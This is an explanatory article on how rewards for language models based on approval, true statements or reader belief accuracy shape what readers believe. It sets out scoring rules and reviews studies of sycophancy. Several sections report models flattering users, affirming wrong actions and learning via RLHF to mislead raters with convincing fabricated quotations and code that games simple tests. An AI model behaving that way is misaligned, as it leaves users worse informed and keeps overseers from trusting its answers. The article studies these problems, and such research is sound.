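# Rewarding AI for the accuracy of human beliefs rather than their approval

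## Rewarding approval, true statements or true beliefs

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions usefully. Much of this adjustment uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, some procedure gives the answer a number called a reward, and the training software changes the model slightly to make highly rewarded answers more likely. After many rounds, the model's habits depend heavily on what the reward measures.

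The reward for a system that informs people can measure different things. An approval reward depends on how much people like or prefer an answer. A statement reward depends on whether what the system says is true, or on whether it matches what the system believes. A belief-accuracy reward depends on how close a reader's beliefs are to the truth after reading the answer. Developers already train on approval and correctness at scale, but belief-accuracy rewards have so far appeared mostly in research. A clear, correct answer to a simple question usually scores well on all of these rewards, so it is easy to treat them as one goal.

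### Learning from what people prefer

The best-known approval reward comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to questions and instructions. They then collect people's preferences between different answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly.

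Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, established this recipe at OpenAI. They hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. The reward model learned to give each answer a score r, so that the gap between two scores matched the odds of a contractor preferring one answer to the other:

probability of preferring X to Y = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

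If the scores are equal, a contractor is equally likely to choose either answer. If X scores one point higher, a contractor would choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. In the last step the researchers also subtracted a penalty when the model drifted too far from its starting point, because the reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement. A language model that optimises against it too hard will find answers that score well without being good.

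Truth enters the formula only through people's rankings of the answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked the contractors who did the ranking to consider truthfulness along with everything else that makes an answer useful. The researchers prioritized helpfulness during training and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what each customer wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

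Even so, the training made the model more truthful in some respects. Ouyang and colleagues found that on tasks such as summarising a given text, the trained model made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they had started from. People dislike falsehoods that they notice, so rewarding approval often rewards truth too. The problem is falsehoods that readers cannot detect or would be glad to hear.

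Lambert adds that the preferred answer in such data is often not correct, because it only has to be better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. This hardly matters for some requests, such as his example of choosing between two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, where preference is the only standard. At the other extreme, some mathematics problems have answers that a program can check, and developers now train on these directly, using what the field calls verifiable rewards. Many questions about health, money or politics fall in between, because they have true answers, or at least better and worse supported ones, but no program can look them up.

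### Scoring a belief

Rewarding accurate beliefs requires a measure of accuracy, and beliefs come in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* (2011) describes a credence as the strength of a person's belief in a claim. It can be written as a probability, so someone who is 70% sure of a claim has a credence of 0.7.

Credences should be calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. But calibration alone is a weak test. If one in five advertised cold remedies works, a person who answers "20%" about every remedy is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good remedy from a bad one.

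Scoring rules give a stricter test, and they come from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was trying to settle a dispute, by then more than fifty years old, over how to grade forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability q and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (q − y)²

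A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain loses 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always saying 50% gives a loss of 0.25 every time. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a forum post on experiments with language models, reports losses between 0.20 and 0.27 for a range of models forecasting events, and 0.15 for a crowd of people.

According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A little algebra shows why his rule works. Let p be the true probability of the event and q the probability that the forecaster reports. The event happens with probability p, at a loss of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, at a loss of q². The expected loss is therefore

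p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term reflects how uncertain the event itself is, and the forecaster can't influence it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so reporting any number other than p raises the expected loss. With p at 0.2, for example, reporting 20% gives an expected loss of 0.16, reporting 0% gives 0.20 and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

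A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the standard definition, in which a rule is proper if reporting the true distribution gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. One example is the absolute difference between q and y. If p is 0.2, the expected loss is 0.2(1 − q) + 0.8q, or 0.2 + 0.6q, which is lowest at q = 0. A forecaster graded this way does best by reporting that the event certainly won't happen, even while believing it has a one in five chance.

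The other common strictly proper rule is the log score, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily: a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite loss, whereas the Brier score never exceeds 1. Both scores are losses in the form given here, so lower is better, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that some authors flip the signs so that higher is better.

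### Grading the system or grading the reader

A developer can apply the same scoring rule to the probability a system states or to the credence a reader ends up with. Grading the system's stated probability gives a statement reward, such as the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). The usual reward for factual questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model trained on it loses nothing by guessing, because admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a confident mistake. The researchers had the model state its confidence q along with each answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward.

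If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true probability. With the log score instead, the model could do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, given with 50% confidence, would earn about −0.19.

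Damani and colleagues tested the reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after deleting some of the paragraphs the model needed. Calibration error, roughly the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37 for the model rewarded only for correctness and 0.03 for the model trained on the combined reward. The two models were almost equally accurate (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively).

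Other statement rewards don't use probabilities and instead check whether each claim is acceptable. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two standards that such a check might apply, truthfulness (saying only what is true) and honesty (saying only what the system believes). The forum post on truth-seeking imagines a chatbot in 1543, trained on church texts, that tells a user the earth does not go round the sun. The answer is honest, because the chatbot believes it, but false.

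Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard and deliberately define it narrowly. They would judge a system by what it said, regardless of how any particular listener reacts, and would almost never require it to volunteer information. They considered judging falsehoods by the harm they cause, but decided that tracing a statement's effects would be too difficult and expensive. They would also like systems to avoid misleading people with true statements, but they treat this as part of "broad" truthfulness, which they think is too vague to enforce.

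*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system rewarded for the accuracy of its readers' beliefs. The system writes a paragraph on a topic. A reader, played by another model during training, uses the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and the system's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model with a statement reward, which depended on whether the paragraph contained the correct answer. Human readers of the belief-trained system's paragraphs were much better calibrated than readers of the statement-trained system's, and got at least as many answers right. However, the researchers had told these readers to ignore anything they already knew about the question, which people outside an experiment do not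 do.

### Four replies about a cold remedy

An example shows what happens when a reader does bring prior opinions along. All its numbers are invented. A user asks an AI system whether a certain supplement shortens colds, and is already 70% sure that it does. The evidence supports a credence of only 20%. The system could give any of four replies:

- Reply A says that the supplement works.
- Reply B says "probably not, I put it at 20%".
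- Reply C says that it certainly does not work.
- Reply D accurately describes one favourable trial and leaves out several larger trials that found no benefit.

The user likes reply A and becomes even more certain. They dislike reply B and discount it, so they move only part of the way. The flat denial in reply C annoys the user most but also has the most effect. Reply D seems well informed and confirms what the user thought.

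| Reply | User's credence afterwards | User's rating out of 10 | Expected Brier loss | Sentence-by-sentence truth check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: it works | 90% | 9 | 0.65 | Fails |
| B: probably not, 20% | 50% | 6 | 0.25 | Passes |
| C: it certainly does not work | 20% | 4 | 0.16 | Fails |
| D: one favourable trial | 80% | 8 | 0.52 | Passes |

The losses follow from the formula for the Brier score, with p at 0.2 and q at the user's credence after reading:

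- A: 0.2 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.002 + 0.648 = 0.65
- B: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5)² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25
- C: 0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16
- D: 0.2 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.008 + 0.512 = 0.52

The user's initial belief of 70% had an expected loss of 0.41, so replies A and D leave the user worse informed than no reply would have. The log score ranks the replies in the same order, with expected losses of 1.86 for A, 0.69 for B, 0.50 for C and 1.33 for D.

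A developer who trains on the ratings reinforces reply A, and so teaches the system sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. In this example, replies that produce more accurate beliefs get lower ratings. Real ratings would not be reversed like this on every question, but nothing in the reward prevents it on questions where people have a favourite answer.

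A developer who trains on belief accuracy reinforces reply C, even though it claims certainty that the supplement doesn't work and the evidence leaves a 20% chance that it does. This user discounts unwelcome news, so the exaggerated claim lowers their belief to the correct 20%. A more trusting user, who took each reply at its word, would end up at 20% after reply B, for a loss of 0.16, and at 0% after reply C, for a loss of 0.20, so the same reward would favour the accurate reply B. The reply that a belief-accuracy reward reinforces therefore depends on how the user interprets what the system says.

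The truth check rejects reply A as unsupported. It also rejects reply C, which is probably right about the supplement but expresses far more confidence than the evidence allows. Replies B and D pass because every sentence in them is true, and a test that checks sentences one at a time cannot detect the omission in D. A reward that scores the system's stated probability, like the one Damani and colleagues used, would favour B over A and C, but it could not grade D, which states no probability.

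So rewarding approval selects A, rewarding belief accuracy selects the overstated C, and a check on each sentence accepts B and D alike. The remaining sections examine this disagreement.

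## What happens to users' beliefs when AI is trained on approval

In the supplement example, training on users' ratings reinforced the reply that confirmed what the user already thought. For this to happen in a real system, the people who rate answers must prefer agreement at least slightly, the reward model must learn that preference, and reinforcement learning must make the system agree habitually. Users must then believe what the agreeable system tells them. Researchers have found evidence for each step, but most experiments cover only one or two, and the one that covers the whole process, from training to people's judgements, had serious faults.

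### How a preference for agreement becomes a habit

Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave an early account of the process in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). According to Lee's summary in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), human raters more often chose answers that matched the user's stated opinion, and so did the reward models trained on human choices. Both sometimes preferred a persuasively written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less accurate. Lee adds in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026) that agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer a rater would choose.

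Even a mild preference among raters for agreement can lead a language model to agree almost all the time. Suppose raters choose an agreeing answer over an equally good disagreeing one 60% of the time. By the formula that links scores to choices, the reward model will score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever scores higher, limited only by a penalty for drifting from its starting point, so the model does not simply reproduce the 60–40 split. If that penalty has weight β, the optimum is to multiply the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescale. With β at 0.1, a model that began by agreeing half the time would end up agreeing about 98% of the time. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and real answers differ in more than whether they agree.

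On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users so noticeably that the company began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to Lee, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened an existing signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI also said that user feedback tends to favour agreeable answers, which increased the sycophancy, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations may have contributed. The company said its tests before release had missed the problem.

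This is a company's explanation of a single incident in which several things changed at once, but it suggests that the source of the approval matters. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors compared answers to other people's questions and had instructions to consider truthfulness. A user who presses thumbs-up has no such instructions and may be judging an answer about their own marriage. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that, according to former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin, developers also trained in sycophancy deliberately, using RLHF, after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

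How often models give in to users depends on the test and on the model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) collects several earlier measurements. In one, a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models from seven families to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. In another, on mathematical and medical questions, models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Lee describes an August 2026 analysis of about 290,000 answers to questions about everyday life. After a user expressed a preference, the 17 models reversed their position between 5% and 56% of the time, and the more capable models did so less often. So developers who train on human preferences can end up with very different amounts of sycophancy in their models.

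### Evidence that fits the user's hypothesis

It may seem that sycophancy only harms people who want to hear that they are right. Batista and Griffiths show that it can also mislead someone who reasons perfectly. They model a user who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The user has seen some initial data d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). After seeing a new piece of evidence d₁, the user updates:

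p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so a hypothesis gains probability if it made the new evidence more likely than its rivals did. As evidence from the real world accumulates, the user gives more and more probability to the hypothesis that predicts the world best. If one of the hypotheses is true, the user's credence in it approaches 1.

Now suppose that the user tells a chatbot their current hypothesis, h\*, and the chatbot picks evidence that would be typical if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates as before. Batista and Griffiths assume that people name a hypothesis with a probability equal to their credence in it, and prove that the average credence afterwards is exactly what it was before:

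average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Across all users, the chatbot supplies exactly the mix of evidence they already expected, so on average they learn nothing. But each user keeps seeing evidence that fits their own hypothesis, so they become increasingly certain of it.

In an example with invented numbers, a gardener is 70% sure that coffee grounds help tomatoes grow. If the grounds do help, 80% of reports from other gardeners will be favourable, and if they don't, 20% will be. Each favourable report therefore multiplies the odds that the grounds help by four, and each unfavourable one divides them by four. If the gardener tells the chatbot "I think they help", it might give them four favourable reports and one unfavourable, which would raise their confidence to over 99%. If the reports had come from the real world and the grounds were useless, the gardener would typically have seen one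 favourable report and four unfavourable, and their confidence would have dropped to about 4%.

By the model's assumption, 70% of these gardeners name the hypothesis that the grounds help and 30% name the opposite. If the conversations go on long enough, the 70% become certain that the grounds help and the 30% become certain that they don't, whatever the truth is. This can happen even if every report the chatbot passes on is genuine. The average credence is still 70%, but the average Brier score gets worse, rising from 0.49 to 0.70 if the grounds are useless and from 0.09 to 0.30 if they work.

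Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule they followed. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people think of something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct, and received a new sequence from a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

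The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot. One version chose sequences that fitted the participant's hypothesis, such as 8, 10, 12 for someone who had guessed "increases by 2". Another chose sequences that broke the hypothesis but still obeyed the true rule, such as 2, 8, 14. A third gave random even numbers from a fixed list, regardless of what the participant said. An "agreeable" version had instructions to make participants feel intelligent and correct, but none about which sequences to choose. The default version had no instructions beyond running the game.

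Of the people who received random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those who saw sequences that disconfirmed their hypothesis, 11.8% with the agreeable chatbot, 8.4% with sequences that confirmed their hypothesis, and 5.9% with the default chatbot. Confidence rose on average in the two groups that found the rule least often, by 9.5 points with confirming sequences and 5.4 points with the default chatbot. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming sequences and by 56.8 points with random ones. Most people in the random group still failed to find the rule, but they became much less sure of a wrong one. Someone whose credence in a wrong rule falls from 80% to 23% cuts their Brier loss from 0.64 to 0.05.

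The most striking result, the comparison between random sequences and the default chatbot, calls for caution because the researchers had not planned it. A planned comparison, between confirming and disconfirming sequences, showed no statistically significant difference in how many people found the rule. People also dropped out at different rates, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the group that saw confirming sequences. Perhaps frustrated people left and those who stayed were better at the puzzle, but this probably doesn't explain the main result. Even if 16.1% of the random group had also left without a final hypothesis, and all of them would have failed, the group's success rate would still be about 25%.

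The puzzle makes the effect more likely, because the typical first guess is a special case of the true rule, so confirming examples are easy to find and teach people little about the rule. The puzzle is also abstract, with nothing at stake. The experiment can't show that approval training caused the default chatbot's behaviour, and Batista and Griffiths list it as only one possible cause. The model may also have taken a stated hypothesis as a request for supporting examples, or continued the conversation in the most consistent way.

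### Advice about personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots whether they behaved well in an argument, a question with no answer key. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions and self-image as well as their factual claims. They sent thousands of requests for advice to 11 models and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They compared these with replies from human advice columnists and popular replies on Reddit.

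The paper, published in *Science*, says that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a phrase many news reports repeated. The correct figure is 49 percentage points. Humans endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that baseline. A 49% increase on 39% would put the average model at about 58%. But according to The Decoder, which reproduces the chart, even the least sycophantic model was at 77%, 38 points above the baseline, and the most sycophantic was at 94%, 55 points above. On ordinary requests for advice, the average model therefore endorsed the user nearly nine times out of ten, more than twice as often as people did.

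Cheng and colleagues calculated these rates using only replies that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the user's action. For the typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 general advice questions. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), also gives rates based on all replies. Most models still endorsed users more than people did, but two of the 11 no longer did so on every set of questions. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

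The *Science* paper includes a harder test, with 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder gives a range from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen. One writer had left their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up.

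Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written a post that Reddit users had condemned, then read a reply that sided either with them or with Reddit. Those who read the supportive reply rated themselves as more in the right, by about 2.0 and 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologize or put things right. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot, over eight rounds. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back.

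Participants who were told that an AI had written the reply trusted the source less than those who were told a person had, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. Its effect on their judgement was also the same whether the tone was warm or machine-like. The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, and rarely encouraged users to consider that person's point of view. In the rule puzzle, too, the chatbot did harm by leaving out examples that would have made people think again.

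These experiments overstate the effect of flattery in one respect. Cheng and colleagues instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference between the groups combines the effects of constant approval and constant disapproval. The experiments had no neutral chatbot to separate the two. The researchers found that people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval, and that GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations, endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. At least the approving side of the comparison was therefore realistic.

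The experiments also differ in whether the accuracy of people's beliefs can be judged. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit verdict gives a rough standard, and the supportive replies moved people away from it. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, so although the chatbot changed what people believed about their own behaviour, it may have moved some of them closer to the truth.

In an experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), described by Lee, 438 people each picked a relationship problem that they cared about and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or, for comparison, a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their own thoughts further. The default model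 produced nearly the same results as the validating one. The experiment shows that a rating given at the end of a conversation would reward the validating chatbot, even though it made people think less. Hall and Hart did not test whether anyone's beliefs became more accurate, and a person can write at length and feel well informed while being wrong.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people's political opinions similarly became more extreme after they talked to a sycophantic chatbot. Two of the experiments had more than a thousand participants each.

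### Answers that raters cannot easily check

Unlike these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained models and then measured how well people could judge their answers. The researchers used two tasks with known solutions. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. The researchers trained the models with RLHF, using two reward models for the reading task. For programming, they imitated a hurried human checker by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged answers the models gave before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

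The training made people more likely to accept the answers but barely changed how often the answers were correct. Approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading task, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on programming. On reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that people judged correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. On programming, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing quotations. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tend to try.

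Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than after RLHF. On the reading task, the reward did not depend on the model's explanations, which were so unconvincing that people often said they were unsure. This is a drawback of statement rewards, because a correct answer does little for readers who don't believe it. On the programming task, however, people's confidence became better calibrated.

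Other researchers later examined the code and found faults that weaken the paper's claim about ordinary RLHF. During training on the reading task, the software cut each story to its first 482 tokens, so in most cases the model lacked the information it needed to find the right answer. The reward model never saw the story and could score an argument only on how good it sounded, so training could make the model more persuasive but not more accurate. When these researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

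The critics repeated one of the reading experiments with the full stories, a newer model that could handle long texts, and instructions to reason before answering. This time reward and accuracy rose together. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy was much lower, although it no longer fell during training. They did not repeat the human ratings or retrain the programming models, for which the software had cut only about 30% of the problem descriptions. The original team replied that such cuts are common in training software, and that withholding the story simulated the situation of raters who have no time to check long documents.

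The human judgements are still informative, since people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But in the reading results, neither the model nor the reward had the information needed to identify the correct answer, so these results are little evidence of how often training has this effect when both have that information.

### Reasons to keep training on approval

Approval has a practical advantage over every alternative because it needs no answer key. Wen and colleagues used true correctness as their standard, but establishing it normally requires several experts with unlimited time, which they consider too expensive for training at scale. A thumbs-up is free and available for any question users ask. Approval also carries some information about truth. When Ouyang and colleagues trained their model on approval, it made things up roughly half as often.

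Approval also applies to requests that have no factual answer to score. Batista and Griffiths argue mainly against sycophancy, but they accept that following the user's lead is often right in creative work. Someone who asks for a sadder ending to a story is not mistaken about anything. Lee points out that a chatbot may be accurate but cruel if it begins by contradicting a person who needs comfort. Lee adds that someone who blames themselves for a partner's abuse may need to hear that it isn't their fault. That reassurance is also accurate, so a system trained to disagree would get it wrong.

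The argument from respect is harder to settle. Adults are entitled to decide what kind of help they want, and a developer who overrides their ratings in favour of its own idea of the truth is claiming to know better. But following users' ratings respects their judgement only if they know what they are rating, and users of sycophantic chatbots often don't. Cheng and colleagues found that participants described the chatbot as objective or unbiased in 7% of written comments about the sycophantic version and 8% of those about the critical one, a difference that could easily be chance. Some users of the sycophantic version apparently thought they were getting an impartial opinion. They might have rated it differently if they had been told it was instructed to agree with them.

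Developers can also reduce sycophancy while still training on approval. Lee reports that Lorenzo De la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran 1,280 conversations between eight AI models and simulated users with delusions. Instructing the models not to reinforce beliefs just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed the delusions by 73.8%. No real people took part, so the effect on anyone's beliefs is unknown. Developers also face a commercial difficulty, because Hall and Hart's participants were less keen to return to a chatbot that challenged them.

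### Waiting for the consequences

Another fix keeps the ratings but changes when people give them. A user who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and the advice influences that guess. If a shopping assistant says a television has a feature it lacks, the customer is pleased when they buy it and annoyed a day later. Real ratings seem to have the same weakness. The Decoder reports that Anthropic analysed 1.5 million conversations with its model Claude and found that some users at first gave good ratings to conversations that had undermined their decision-making.

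Liang and colleagues proposed a solution in *RLHS* (2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. Waiting for real consequences would make training very slow, so they simulated a plausible outcome and showed it to the evaluator before asking for a rating. They tested this in settings where an AI system advises a customer, such as online shopping. Models trained on hindsight ratings helped people achieve their goals more often and left them more satisfied than models trained on immediate ratings.

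Shopping suits the method because the consequences arrive quickly and are easy to interpret. The rule puzzle would suit it too, because participants who learned the true rule before rating the chatbot would probably think less of one that had only confirmed their guesses. Personal conflicts are harder, because a user who refuses to apologize and loses a friend never sees what an apology would have achieved, and can take the loss as proof that the friend was unreasonable. Similarly, a user who takes the cold supplement never sees how the cold would have gone without it, and can credit the supplement for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

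Ratings given in hindsight also depend partly on luck. Bad advice that works out nine times in ten will get nine good ratings, and a forecaster who correctly gives an 80% chance of success will disappoint one client in five. A proper scoring rule allows for this because the true probability gets the best score over many forecasts, but a satisfaction rating doesn't work this way. Simulating several possible outcomes for the evaluator can reduce the role of luck, but the result depends on the quality of the simulator. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the supplement works, it will show a quick recovery, and the evaluator will approve of the bad advice even with hindsight.

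Even ratings given with accurate hindsight measure whether people are happy with how things went, not whether their beliefs are true. For example, a salesperson might invent a fault in one television to steer a customer towards a better one. The customer may be satisfied for years and still believe the first television was faulty.

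## How to reward a system for the accuracy of a reader's beliefs

A satisfied user can still hold a false belief, so a developer who cares about beliefs has to measure them directly. In 2024 Band and colleagues worked out how to do this for a system that writes whole paragraphs. They start with a user who reads the system's text and later makes a decision, such as a doctor who asks a model for a note on a patient and then chooses a treatment. If the model can't determine the diagnosis, a confident guess may lead the doctor to treat the wrong condition, while a refusal to answer gives the doctor no information. A note that gives condition A a 60% chance and names B and C as alternatives lets the doctor weigh the options.

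The most direct method would be to reward the system based on the result of the treatment. But developers would then have to trace how what each user learned affected their decisions, and what followed from those decisions. Band and colleagues instead reward the system based on an earlier step, the accuracy of the doctor's forecast of what the patient has.

### The reward for one reader and one question

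The model receives a query and writes a text z. Later the reader faces a related question x, whose true answer is y. The reader uses the text to give each possible answer a probability, and this set of probabilities is the forecast f(x, z). The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer:

reward = log f(x, z)_y

The model's reward is 0 if the reader is certain of the truth, −0.69 if the reader gives it a 50% probability, and −2.30 if the reader gives it 10%.

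One test question was what Hiram Percy Maxim, who invented the car muffler, invented for guns. The answer is the silencer. A model that Band and colleagues had trained for factual correctness wrote that he invented the Maxim machine gun. The belief-trained model gave the Maxim gun 50%, the silencer 25% and "the machine gun" another 25%. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gives the right answer, so a reader who adopts the belief-trained model's probabilities earns it −1.39. A reader who believes the other model gives the silencer no chance. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so in training the researchers raised any probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001, which makes the reward −9.21. Hedging slightly lowers the reward when the model's best guess is right. On a question whose answer is *Treasure Island*, the belief-trained model gave that book 75%, for a reward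 of −0.29, while stating the answer with certainty would have earned 0.

The expected reward is highest when the reader's forecast matches the true probabilities. If answer i is correct with probability p_i and the reader gives it f_i, the expected reward is the sum of p_i log f_i over all the answers. A forecast equal to the true probabilities would earn the sum of p_i log p_i. The difference is

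shortfall = sum of p_i log(p_i / f_i)

This quantity, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the forecast equals the true probabilities and positive otherwise.

A trivia question has a fixed answer, so its true probability is 1 and the ideal text leaves the reader certain of it. A model can't reliably write that text if it is unsure of the answer. Suppose it answers 100 questions with two possible answers each, has the same confidence in every guess, and gets 70 right. If readers give each guess a probability of f, the average reward is 0.7 log f + 0.3 log(1 − f), which is highest at f = 0.7. The model therefore earns the most reward when readers' confidence in its guesses matches how often they are right.

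Readers can make good decisions with such forecasts. Suppose a wrong answer loses 1 point and saying "I don't know" loses 0.3. A reader whose confidence is calibrated minimizes their average loss by answering whenever that confidence is above 70%. Band and colleagues show that choices of this kind only require confidence in the top answer to be calibrated. More complicated decisions require the whole forecast to be calibrated.

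### Training with a surrogate reader

Training takes tens of thousands of forecasts, too many to collect from people. Band and colleagues took their questions and answers from TriviaQA, a large public collection of trivia. Another model turned each question into a request for a paragraph, for example about the book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel, so the request contains almost the whole question that the reader will face. But a doctor who asks for a note on a patient may later face many questions, and a note written to answer one of them could help little with the others.

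The researchers trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. They first taught it to express confidence in words. For each of 10,000 requests, they sampled eight paragraphs from it and had a larger model, Claude 2, merge them into one, stating each claim with a confidence that depended on how many of the eight contained it. A model's answers tend to agree across samples when it has learned the fact and to vary when it hasn't, so the merged paragraph reflects the small model's confidence. The researchers then trained the small model to write such paragraphs in a single attempt, a step they call summary distillation.

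The next step was reinforcement learning on 40,000 further questions, with a surrogate reader in place of a person. The surrogate is two models trained to imitate Claude's forecasts. One lists the answers that a paragraph offers to the question, and the other assigns each answer a probability. Band and colleagues argue that this task is easy, because when a paragraph includes a probability such as "75%", the surrogate only has to copy it.

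Leaving out a constant, the full reward was

log f(x, z)_y − 5 × |1 − total probability| − 0.1 × log(π(z) / π₀(z))

The second term is needed because the surrogate estimates each probability separately, so the probabilities may not add up to 1. Without it, the model could earn a high reward by offering many answers if the surrogate gave each a high probability. The term also encourages the model to name alternatives, since a paragraph that gives one answer 60% and leaves 40% unassigned loses 2 points. In the third term, π(z) is the probability that the model in training would write the text z, and π₀(z) is the probability that it would have written z before reinforcement learning. This term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point, and here it discourages the model from finding wording that the surrogate misreads.

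### What readers believed afterwards

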